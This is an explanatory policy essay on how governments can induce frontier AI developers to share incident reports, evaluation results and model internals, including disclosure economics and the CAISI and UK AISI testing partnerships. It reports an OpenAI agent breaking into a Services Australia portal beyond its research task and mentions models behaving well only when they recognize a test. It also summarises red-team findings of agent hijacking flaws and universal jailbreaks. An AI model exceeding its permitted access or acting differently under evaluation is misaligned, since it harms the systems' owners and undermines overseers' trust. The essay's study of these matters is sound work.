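# What gets AI developers to share safety information with governments

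## What governments want to know and why developers hold it back

Companies that build advanced AI systems know far more about them than the governments that must deal with the consequences when one fails. The gap is widest for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff monitor a model during training, test it for dangerous abilities before anyone outside can use it, and read the logs when it malfunctions. A government mostly sees the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) attributes the regulators' disadvantage to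 limited in-house expertise, poor visibility into proprietary systems and companies' use of trade secrecy.

Governments can try to get the safety information developers hold back by offering inducements, meaning anything that makes sharing more attractive to developers than silence. Some inducements are benefits, such as technical help or a contract. Others offer relief from penalties or legal action, such as a fine or a lawsuit.

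Developers know the most about their systems, but they also have the most to lose by sharing what they know. When a developer reports a dangerous flaw, the public, government agencies and other AI companies benefit, while the developer faces the lawsuits, bad press and lost sales. Even managers who care about safety face this tradeoff while competing with other companies. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers may hesitate to report without some assurance that their rivals will do the same.

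### Three kinds of information

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its developer's limits. One happened in Australia in the early hours of 19 June 2026, after OpenAI had set an internal agent to research medical spending. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser. This one tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance program Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The failed attempt on the health institute, taken alone, would count as a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

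A government that learns of such an event quickly can fix the vulnerability, search its other systems for the same intruder and warn anyone who runs similar software. Governments can learn much the same from near misses before anyone is harmed, but people outside the company may never notice them. Public records are little help. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use and did not track near misses.

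Evaluation results come from tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Governments care most about pre-deployment evaluation, done before a model's public release, because there is still time to make changes. Gailmard and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has warned publicly that advanced AI could raise biosecurity risks. The evidence came from internal studies with domain experts and Anthropic had not published it, though officials may have seen it privately. With results like these, a government could run its own tests, prepare defenses before a release or decide it needs a new rule. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists policy decisions and joint work with developers among the uses for its own test findings.

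Model internals are what ordinary users cannot see, including the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its activations as it runs, its hidden reasoning, the details of its training, and versions without safeguards. Developers frequently lend the US government's testing center models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When a public model refuses to help with a cyberattack, evaluators can't see how much it could help someone who got around the refusal. A version that does not refuse lets them measure that directly. Evaluators can also look in the hidden reasoning for signs that a model behaved well only because it had recognized a test.

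Real cases mix the three kinds of information. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the Australian breach took place "during internal training and evaluation", and the agent lacked the safeguards of public models. A complete report would therefore describe what the agent did, what earlier tests had shown about its hacking ability, and how OpenAI had trained it. A company might willingly share what the agent did but refuse to share how it was trained. Kolt and colleagues, a group of ten of whom three did the work at Google DeepMind, allow for that reluctance in their proposal. Incident reports and evaluation results would go to governments, other participating developers and independent experts, while training details would go only to governments.

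### What telling costs

A developer that shares safety information risks lawsuits, regulatory action, leaks to competitors or the public, bad publicity, a delayed release and the theft of sensitive material, and these risks are greater for some developers than for others.

Developers have the most to fear from lawsuits, regulators and publicity when they share information about incidents, because an incident has a date and often a victim. A written report amounts to an admission, and in a US civil suit the victim's lawyers can demand it through discovery, when each side obtains documents from the other. An AI agent that enters someone's computers without permission may also raise questions of criminal and privacy law. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a note on recent cases by the law firm Sparke Helmore, examines those questions for Australia. Even telling an official something informally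 can have legal effects. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides on practice at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger formal reporting duties.

OpenAI's experience in Australia gives some idea of the political consequences of disclosure. The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and it strengthened the Labor government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027, Information Age reported. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had to answer to Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted that it had botched its handling of the matter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Much of the anger was about the delay rather than the disclosure itself. The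 prime minister complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI might have suffered much less political damage if it had reported the breach earlier.

The more immediate risk for a developer in sharing evaluation results is a delayed launch. A worrying result before release gives officials a reason to ask for more tests or stronger safeguards, while rivals keep selling. Test results also create a slower legal risk because they record what a company knew and when. If the model later causes the harm that the tests pointed to, a plaintiff will want them as evidence. Kolt and colleagues argue that a legal obligation to disclose safety tests may therefore deter some developers from testing rigorously. Later incentives to share could not then bring out the missing information, because it would never have been produced.

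The effect of publicity is harder to predict for evaluations than for incidents. A finding that a model is alarmingly good at breaking into computers can attract some customers, while a finding that its safeguards fail would not. Developers are probably more willing to volunteer the first kind of result, so published evaluations may not be a sign of general openness.

Developers hold back model internals mainly because they fear theft and competition. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the product and can try to remove its safeguards, and a rival that learns how a developer trained a model can avoid many expensive experiments. Lawsuits are less of a concern, since a file of weights does not by itself show wrongdoing. Developers mainly want to know whether the recipient can keep the material secure, however good its intentions. Kolt and colleagues list interception by malicious actors,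 misuse by the intended recipients and weak institutional capacity among the main obstacles to any reporting scheme. The US agreements of May 2026 allow for testing in classified environments, which should ease part of the concern.

Public-records laws are a problem for all three kinds. Australia's industry department, DISR (2026), released an email that had told officials about OpenAI's plan to open an Australian office, even though its subject line was "Confidential briefing" and its text called the news "commercially confidential". The content was trivial, and freedom-of-information laws commonly exempt trade secrets, so the example is weak evidence about whether dangerous test results would be released. But it shows that a company's confidentiality label does not by itself prevent release. Information can also become public through parliament. The messages about the Medicare breach became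 public on 23 November, less than eleven weeks after OpenAI's first email to Services Australia, because a senator asked for them.

### Who asks, and how voluntary the answer is

Two government bodies make many of the requests for safety information. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It is industry's main contact in the US government for testing and focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's current description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses a newer name for the center. Its testing agreements date from its time as CAISI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May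 2026, some on unreleased models, but it has only $10 million a year, lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has tested more than 30 models. It says its work with companies gives it access to leading models before deployment and "privileged access to their development approaches".

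Both bodies depend on developers' cooperation, which people usually call voluntary. One way to judge how voluntary an arrangement is would be to look at what happens to a company that refuses. Sometimes nothing happens. Sometimes the company loses something it wanted, such as free testing by government specialists. And sometimes the government making the request also awards contracts, enforces laws and could restrict the product, so refusing is risky even if nobody says so.

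Recent American arrangements are hard to place on that scale. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News noted that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A company may find it easy to decline a request from a small testing center, but harder to decline the same request from the president's own staff, even if it is still called voluntary.

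### How to tell whether an inducement works

An inducement works if it gets a developer to share information that the government lacked and that would not have come out otherwise. The information must also arrive early enough for the government to act on it, and some of it must be damaging to the developer.

Counts of reports or evaluations do not answer the first question. The 40 American evaluations and the 30 models tested in Britain show that developers gave governments access to their models many times, but not how often officials learned something that the company had not already told them and was not about to publish. Outsiders have even less evidence in the American case because CAISI no longer publishes its findings.

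A late report can have several causes. In the Medicare case, about eight weeks passed between the breach and the date by which OpenAI's security team had documented it, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company took another four weeks to email Services Australia. It used an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard only nine days after the email. An incentive to report acts most directly on the four-week delay. The eight-week delay depends on how hard a developer looks, and the government was responsible for the nine-day delay. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two other incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later. A developer cannot report what it has not yet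 found, although a good enough reward for reporting might persuade it to search.

The question about damaging information is meant to catch developers that share only what suits them. A developer that shares its successes and its rivals' weaknesses gives a government something useful, but the inducement has not overcome its reasons for hiding the rest. The Medicare email partly passes this test, because it admitted that an OpenAI model had run commands on a government server but described the matter as a "security vulnerability".

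It is usually hardest to establish whether the information would have come out anyway. The victim of a hack may discover it and go public, in which case the developer gives up little by disclosing it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not notice for a week what its agent was doing, which gave the target ample time to find out first. But Services Australia began investigating only after OpenAI wrote to it, so that disclosure probably did bring out new information. Evaluation results and model internals rarely have an outside victim who could raise the alarm, so they stay inside the company unless it chooses to share them or someone leaks them or blows the whistle. An inducement that brings them out is therefore more valuable, but its failures are much harder to see. Gailmard and colleagues warn that even voluntary systems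 with liability protections may suffer from under-reporting.

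## When it pays a company to report on itself

Suppose a developer finds that its model has done something harmful and that nobody outside the company has noticed. It can tell the government or keep quiet, and either choice may cost it money. Five quantities are enough for a rough model of the decision:

- D is the cost of disclosing, including the lawsuits, fines, bad publicity and delays that follow a report.
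- R is the relief a government offers to a company that reports, such as a smaller fine or protection from lawsuits.
- S is the value of what the government gives back, such as technical help.
- p is the chance that the matter comes out anyway, through a victim, a journalist, an investigator or an employee.
- L is the company's loss if the matter comes out after the company concealed it.

Reporting costs the company D − R − S. Concealment costs nothing if the secret holds and L if it does not, which averages out at p × L. So the company reports when

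D − R − S < p × L

Suppose D = 40, S = 5, p = 0.2 and L = 100, which are made-up numbers whose units could be millions of dollars. Without relief, reporting costs 35 and concealment costs 20 on average, so the company hides the problem. If the government offers relief of 20, reporting costs only 15 and the company reports. Without relief, it also reports if the chance of exposure doubles to 0.4, because concealment then costs 40 on average. Doubling the loss after concealment, for example with a heavy fine for failing to report, has the same effect.

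| What the government does | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | What the company does | What the problem costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 20 | Conceals | 20 |
| Offers relief of 15 | 20 | 20 | Indifferent | 20 |
| Offers relief of 20 | 15 | 20 | Reports | 15 |
| Raises the chance of exposure to 0.4 | 35 | 40 | Reports | 35 |
| Raises the loss after concealment to 200 | 35 | 40 | Reports | 35 |

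The numbers would differ for each kind of safety information. For an incident with an outside victim, p may be fairly high, but for a bad evaluation result it could be as low as 0.05. The expected loss from concealment is then just 5, and the relief needed to get the developer to disclose the result rises from 15 to 30. Model internals are even harder to obtain. A developer usually breaks no rule by keeping its weights private, so it has little to lose if people find out. Relief from lawsuits does not address its fears of theft and competition, so a government that wants model internals has to lower D, by showing that it can keep the material secure, or give the developer something worth more than what it loses by disclosing.

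The company's decision depends on its own estimate of p, which may be far from the truth, and on its attitude to risk. A cautious company would pay more than 20 to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing 100, so it would need somewhat less relief than the formula implies.

### How much relief is too much

Relief can make a company less careful. Without relief, the company expects a problem of this sort to cost it 20. With relief of 15, it reports the problem and still pays 20, but with certainty. Relief above 15 lowers that cost, which makes preventing the problem less valuable to the company. Suppose a precaution would remove a 10% chance of the problem. It is worth 2 to the company when the problem costs 20, but only 1.5 when relief of 20 has cut the cost to 15. If the precaution costs 1.8, relief of 20 therefore leads the company to stop buying it. A higher chance of exposure makes the precaution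 more valuable, since the problem then costs the company 35 and removing a 10% chance of it is worth 3.5.

Technical help can also reward failure if a company gets it only after something has gone wrong. Giving help to developers in return for sharing their results, good or bad, avoids this problem.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the discount for a confession should be. In its basic model, an authority examines people with probability p, and anyone it catches pays a sanction s. A person who confesses pays a smaller sum, r, and avoids the examination. People who have done harm confess if r is no greater than p × s. If the authority sets r equal to p × s, all of them confess, and nobody has more reason to do harm than before, because the average payment for doing harm is the same. The authority also no longer has to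 pay to examine people who confess.

Kaplow and Shavell recommend a discount of s × (1 − p), where s is the sanction and p is the chance of detection. With a sanction of 100 and a one-in-five chance of detection, the discount is 80. In the example above, disclosing leaves the company 60 better off than getting caught, even before the government does anything. The government's help adds 5, so relief has to supply the remaining 15.

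The right discount therefore depends on how likely the authority was to find out. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a suspect, who should get a large reduction for confessing when the police have little evidence and a small one for confessing after they have gathered a lot. This is a good argument against offering every AI developer the same relief. Suppose the government offers a flat discount of 20. A company that faces a 40% chance of exposure would have reported anyway and paid 35. Now it pays 15 and has much less reason to be careful next time. A company that faces a 5% chance still says nothing, because reporting would cost it 15 and it expects to pay only 5 if it stays silent. The government gives up 20 and gets no new information. Relief that shrinks once an investigator or a journalist starts asking questions would avoid some of this waste, although it still wouldn't persuade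 the second company to report.

Kaplow and Shavell thought that, in practice, authorities tended to give too little relief. Reductions for people who came forward were often modest, even when those who kept quiet had a good chance of escaping punishment. They also suggested that some people stay silent because they underestimate the risk or size of the penalty, and others because they do not know they have done anything wrong. A firm might not realize, for instance, that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Similarly, a developer whose agents produce far more logs than its staff can read could easily be unaware of a violation.

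Their theory fits AI imperfectly because the main gain in their model is the money an authority saves on examinations, and governments examine few AI developers to begin with. Governments want the information itself. Kaplow and Shavell mention that benefit only in a footnote, where they observe that early word of a toxic spill can make it easier to limit the damage. It probably deserves much more weight for AI. If a report lets a government close a security hole in hundreds of systems, relief above 15 may be justified even if it makes developers somewhat less careful. Such relief is harder to justify when the report concerns a harm that is over and unlikely to recur.

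### Why silence does not give companies away

In theory, outsiders should assume the worst about every company that keeps quiet. If they did, governments would hardly need to offer inducements to disclose. Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers in his model expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

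Suppose developers test their models' safeguards and get scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and customers can check any score a developer publishes. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model would score about 50. Every developer that scored above 50 therefore gains by publishing. Customers then know that the developers that haven't published average 25, so those above 25 publish as well. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

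Bommasani and colleagues found that AI companies had yet to settle on any norms for transparency. One reason may be that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. Economists concluded from his work that managers cannot prove they have no information, as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) explain in *Random Disclosure Costs*. A company with bad news can therefore stay silent and appear to have nothing to disclose.

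Suppose one developer in four never ran the safeguard test. Developers that ran it and scored below 33 then do better by keeping quiet. Half of the silent developers have no score, and their models would average 50 if tested. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they assume a score of 33 for every silent developer, and one that scored 30 would look worse if it published.

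Unraveling can also fail because disclosure hurts the developer. Suppose every developer has run the test, but publishing the result hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points of reputation. Developers that scored below 20 then stay silent, and customers correctly assume that the silent developers average 10. A developer that scored 15 would end up with the equivalent of 5 if it published, so it prefers to stay silent and have customers assume it scored 10.

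Costs do not always have this effect. Bertomeu and colleagues show that companies may still disclose everything when large losses are common enough, because outsiders then judge silence so harshly that even companies with poor results will bear the cost of disclosing them. They also found a good deal of bad news in managers' earnings forecasts, which they explain by costs that differ between companies and that outsiders cannot observe. So some developers may volunteer bad results while others in a similar position do not, and silence does not necessarily mean that a developer's models are worse.

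People may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory experiment in which Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had volunteers play a simple disclosure game. Players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended heavily on their beliefs about the people on the other side, who were not suspicious enough when information was withheld.

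Incidents are probably the hardest case for unraveling, because a developer that has had none cannot prove that it isn't hiding any. Evaluation results are more promising. If developers agreed to run a standard test before every release, outsiders would know that a result existed, and a company that kept quiet could no longer pretend it had nothing to report.

Suspicion also has to hurt the company. Customers can stop buying a product they distrust, but a government testing center with no power over a silent developer can do little about its suspicions. In the worked example, if silence alone lost the company 15 in business, concealment would cost it 35 instead of 20, and the government would not need to offer any relief.

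*No news is good news* models managers who risk a lawsuit if they hide bad news, and finds that the threat of litigation can make the market less suspicious of silence. That is reasonable if the threat works, because most companies with bad news will have disclosed it. But if outsiders overestimate how often concealment is punished, a weak penalty could do harm, because customers would worry less while companies kept hiding bad news.

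### Reasons not to look

The discussion so far assumes that the company has already found its problem, but a company may prefer not to find out. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that economic incentives may keep AI companies from thoroughly researching anything that could hurt their products' sales or regulatory treatment.

Penalties meant to encourage reporting can make this worse, because they are often harshest for a company that knew about its problem. Suppose a company that never looked loses 60 instead of 100 when its problem comes out, since it can plead ignorance. If it has a problem, not looking costs it 12 on average. Looking, finding the problem and reporting it with relief of 20 costs 15, plus the expense of the search. Relief of 20 is therefore enough to persuade a company that already knows about its problem to report it, but relief would have to exceed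 23 before it made sense for a company to look.

Looking for problems also has benefits that these numbers don't include. A developer that finds a fault early can fix it before anyone gets hurt, and customers want products that work. That is probably why developers test their models as much as they do. They are likely to be most tempted not to look when a search can reveal little except liability, such as a search of old logs for break-ins that nobody has complained about.

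Companies that must disclose what they know about risks can still be tempted not to look for them. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) consider firms that decide how much to learn about their products' risks and, if the law lets them, whether to tell consumers. Mandatory disclosure is clearly better for information firms already have. But firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold unfavorable findings, and the extra knowledge could make voluntary disclosure better for society overall. Kolt and colleagues have much the same concern about legal duties to disclose safety tests.

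It's unclear how far this argument applies to AI. A government gains nothing from extra tests if the developer neither shares the results nor acts on them. The case for the voluntary rule is stronger if developers privately use the bad results to improve their models.

One remedy is to reward companies for looking for violations as well as for reporting them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors, rules that protect a company from a specified legal consequence if it meets specified conditions. A company that discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it could receive a reduced penalty or immunity, with exceptions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. Without the audit requirement, the rule would reward a company that found a problem by chance as much as one that looked for it.

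The other remedy is to penalize ignorance more heavily. If a court or regulator treated a failure to run standard tests as harshly as concealment, the company that never looked would again stand to lose 100. Not looking would cost it 20, and relief of 20 would be enough to make it search and report if the search cost less than 5. This works only for tests that a competent developer should obviously have run. A penalty for not looking would be hard to justify if nobody had thought of the danger.

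### Benefits that go to everyone else

Even a company that looks will count only its own gains and losses, although much of the benefit of a safety warning goes to others. Safety knowledge is in this sense a public good, which many people can benefit from at once whether or not they helped pay for it. Companies tend to supply too little of such goods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may lack enough reason to invest in reducing them. In the worked example, even if a report were worth 60 to the rest of the world, the company would still compare 35 with 20 and keep quiet.

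Developers could reward one another for reporting by sharing their reports. Suppose a company that reports also sees the reports of four rivals, each worth 4 to it. The value of what it gets back rises from 5 to 21, so the cost of reporting falls to 19 and the company reports without any relief from the government. If only three rivals take part, the cost is 23 and the company drops out. The others then have one fewer report to gain, and they may drop out too. A government can help by making sure that only companies that contribute reports can see the shared ones.

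Some of the ways reporting helps rivals directly hurt the company that reports. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and started a program called Project Glasswing to help defenders patch their systems. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

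*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence that its system is dangerous and must decide whether to publish a warning. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves. But because dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, a rival infers from the warning that the laboratory may be ahead. The rival may then speed up its own research, which raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both of them. A laboratory with a valuable lead has the most to lose from a faster rival, so in the model the most advanced laboratories, which are presumably the ones governments most want to hear from, keep quiet more often than others.

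In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly. A larger reward for reporting raises the publishing shares to 33% and 50%, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and an accident becomes more likely than if no laboratory could warn anyone. In the model, this cannot happen without an outside reward, because a laboratory whose only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would also hurt it publishes only when the protection outweighs the danger of a faster race.

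Ding picked these numbers to illustrate the theory, and there is little evidence that real companies behave this way. OpenAI expanded its own program of restricted access to cybersecurity tools soon after Anthropic's announcement, but that program had existed since February. Ding acknowledges that no one can tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release plans. An example from mathematics is better evidence that laboratories watch each other closely. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

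If the effect is real, a government can limit it by letting laboratories warn defenders without telling rivals. When Ding adds a confidential channel to the example, with the same outside reward as a public warning, the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%. Reporting rises to 31% among advanced laboratories and 33% among the others, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. This happens even though confidential reports reach fewer defenders and about two thirds of the advanced laboratories that report still do so publicly.

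## Technical help in exchange for early access to models

Developers already have a fairly confidential way to show powerful models to the American and British governments. Under voluntary agreements, a developer gives CAISI or UK AISI access to a model, often before its release. The institute's specialists measure what the model can do, try to break its safeguards and report their findings to the developer, including flaws to fix. The government gets early access in exchange for this expert testing. In the earlier worked example, the government's help was worth only 5 to the company. If it were worth 25, the company would report its problem without any legal relief.

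### What each side gets

Frontier developers employ many security researchers and can pay outside firms to look for flaws. They have more trouble hiring people who know how foreign intelligence services break into networks, or which of a model's answers would really help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that governments have particularly deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling (working out who might attack a system and how).

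A government agency can sometimes help a company benefit from secret knowledge without revealing it. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, on a classifier that automatically flags signs of nuclear misuse in conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier is already in use and that early data suggest it works well on real conversations. The company also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that rival companies could build similar classifiers.

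UK AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its testing is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Developers want the security help but have less reason to want officials to understand exactly how dangerous a new model is, so the help is partly what they get in return for letting officials find out.

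Under this arrangement, a developer hands over a model and the testers look for flaws themselves, so the developer does not have to admit to anything. Even a company that would rather not search for a flaw may learn of one. But the testers learn only about the model they are given. If one of the developer's AI agents broke into a government website last month, a test of a new model's safeguards would not reveal it.

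The help also takes up the developer's staff time and may cause delays. The developer has to fit the tests into its release schedule, set up a secure connection to the model and protect its trade secrets, as Haven pointed out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024).

Developers probably have other reasons to take part besides free testing. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that Congress should strengthen CAISI, as part of a single national safety regime. A company that wants such a regime has a reason to make federal testing succeed, whatever the testers find, so it is hard to say how much of the access governments have received is due to the technical help.

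### From the Bletchley pledge to the 2026 agreements

The exchange began in November 2023, when leading developers agreed to let governments test their models at the first international AI safety summit, hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park. Haven found that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, but OpenAI, as far as outsiders could tell, had shared models only after their launch. In April 2024 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

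Part of the difficulty was that neither side had done this before. UK AISI was only a few months old and had few useful findings to show developers. Developers had already received some good publicity for making the pledge, and keeping it brought them few further benefits.

The American agreements of August 2024 described the exchange more clearly. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The institute would receive major new models before and after release, do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. It would prepare this feedback in close collaboration with the British institute, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

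One of the first results was a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which the company released on 5 December 2024. Both institutes had access to the model for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings before the release. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

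According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes concluded that o1 was roughly as capable as models already on the market, except at some challenges involving cryptography. In the American test, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. In the British test, which used a different set of 47 challenges, o1 solved 36% of the tasks at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, compared with 46% for the best earlier model.

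The two institutes called their results preliminary, partly because they had limited time. The version of o1 they tested also had trouble using software tools, and they warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. The test showed that two governments could examine a frontier model before its launch, but it is weak evidence that exchanging technical help for early access leads to the disclosure of bad news, because OpenAI had little to lose from a report that found its new model much like the old ones.

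The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its terms. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. The announcements suggest a change of emphasis, since NIST wrote mostly about safety risks in 2024 and about national security and the state of international AI competition in 2026.

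CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations comes from the same announcement, which did not separate pre-release tests from later ones or break the figure down by company. If all the evaluations took place after the first agreements in August 2024, CAISI completed about two a month with a small staff, so many of them may have been narrow. Developers frequently provide models with weakened safeguards, which probably reveals more about how far they cooperate than the number of evaluations does, because they have to prepare these versions specially and trust the testers with them.

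Britain has also extended its agreements. UK AISI has signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

### The flaws that testers found in 2025

The best evidence that developers get something useful in return comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf, and found two security flaws that OpenAI had not known about. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless. They then got past those protections by combining flaws in ordinary software with a weakness in the AI model, with an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed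 the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's staff understand how the system worked, but they attacked the product after its release, when people were already using it with these flaws. In this case, the continuing relationship with OpenAI was at least as useful as access before launch, which gets most of the attention in discussions of AI testing.

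UK AISI worked with OpenAI on a different problem, testing the safeguards meant to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. The work started in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI tested them again.

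UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining the filters that detect misuse. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

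Both institutes also tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. They found weaknesses before and after the classifiers went into use. Anthropic could patch some of them individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a more basic problem that led the company to rebuild its safeguard architecture. The testers also questioned Anthropic's assumptions about likely threats and pointed out where it needed more evidence.

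These accounts are limited because the companies wrote them. The companies chose which findings to publish and published them after fixing the problems, so a reader cannot tell whether the testers also found problems that remain unsolved. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) endorsed the accounts but mostly referred readers to the companies' own posts.

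Still, the findings were new, and it is embarrassing for a company to admit that its safeguards failed. So the exchange does well on two of the tests of a successful inducement, partly because the developers and the governments wanted the same thing. A security flaw in ChatGPT Agent threatened OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI could fix it in a day without giving up anything it valued. Their interests would overlap less if testers found that a model was dangerously good at designing pathogens, because the developer might have to delay the release or make the product less useful to reduce that danger. The published record contains much less about such cases.

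More recent evidence favors the British institute. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (Transformer, July 2026) notes that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The difference in resources could explain this. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, including part of a loan from a government technology fund, while UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. But CAISI may have found flaws that it or the companies kept secret, so the cards are not a fair measure of its skill.

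### How deep the access goes

How much testers can learn depends on what the developer gives them. The accounts from 2025 and 2026 show several levels of access.

| Level of access | What testers can learn | Known examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves for ordinary users | Open to anyone |
| Model before its release | What it can do while the developer can still change it | Both institutes tested o1 before its launch |
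| Version with fewer or no safeguards | What it could do for someone who got around the safeguards | Developers frequently lend such versions to CAISI, and UK AISI has also had them |
| Design of the safeguards | Where the protections are weakest | OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes; Anthropic gave both institutes prototypes, design details and classifier scores |
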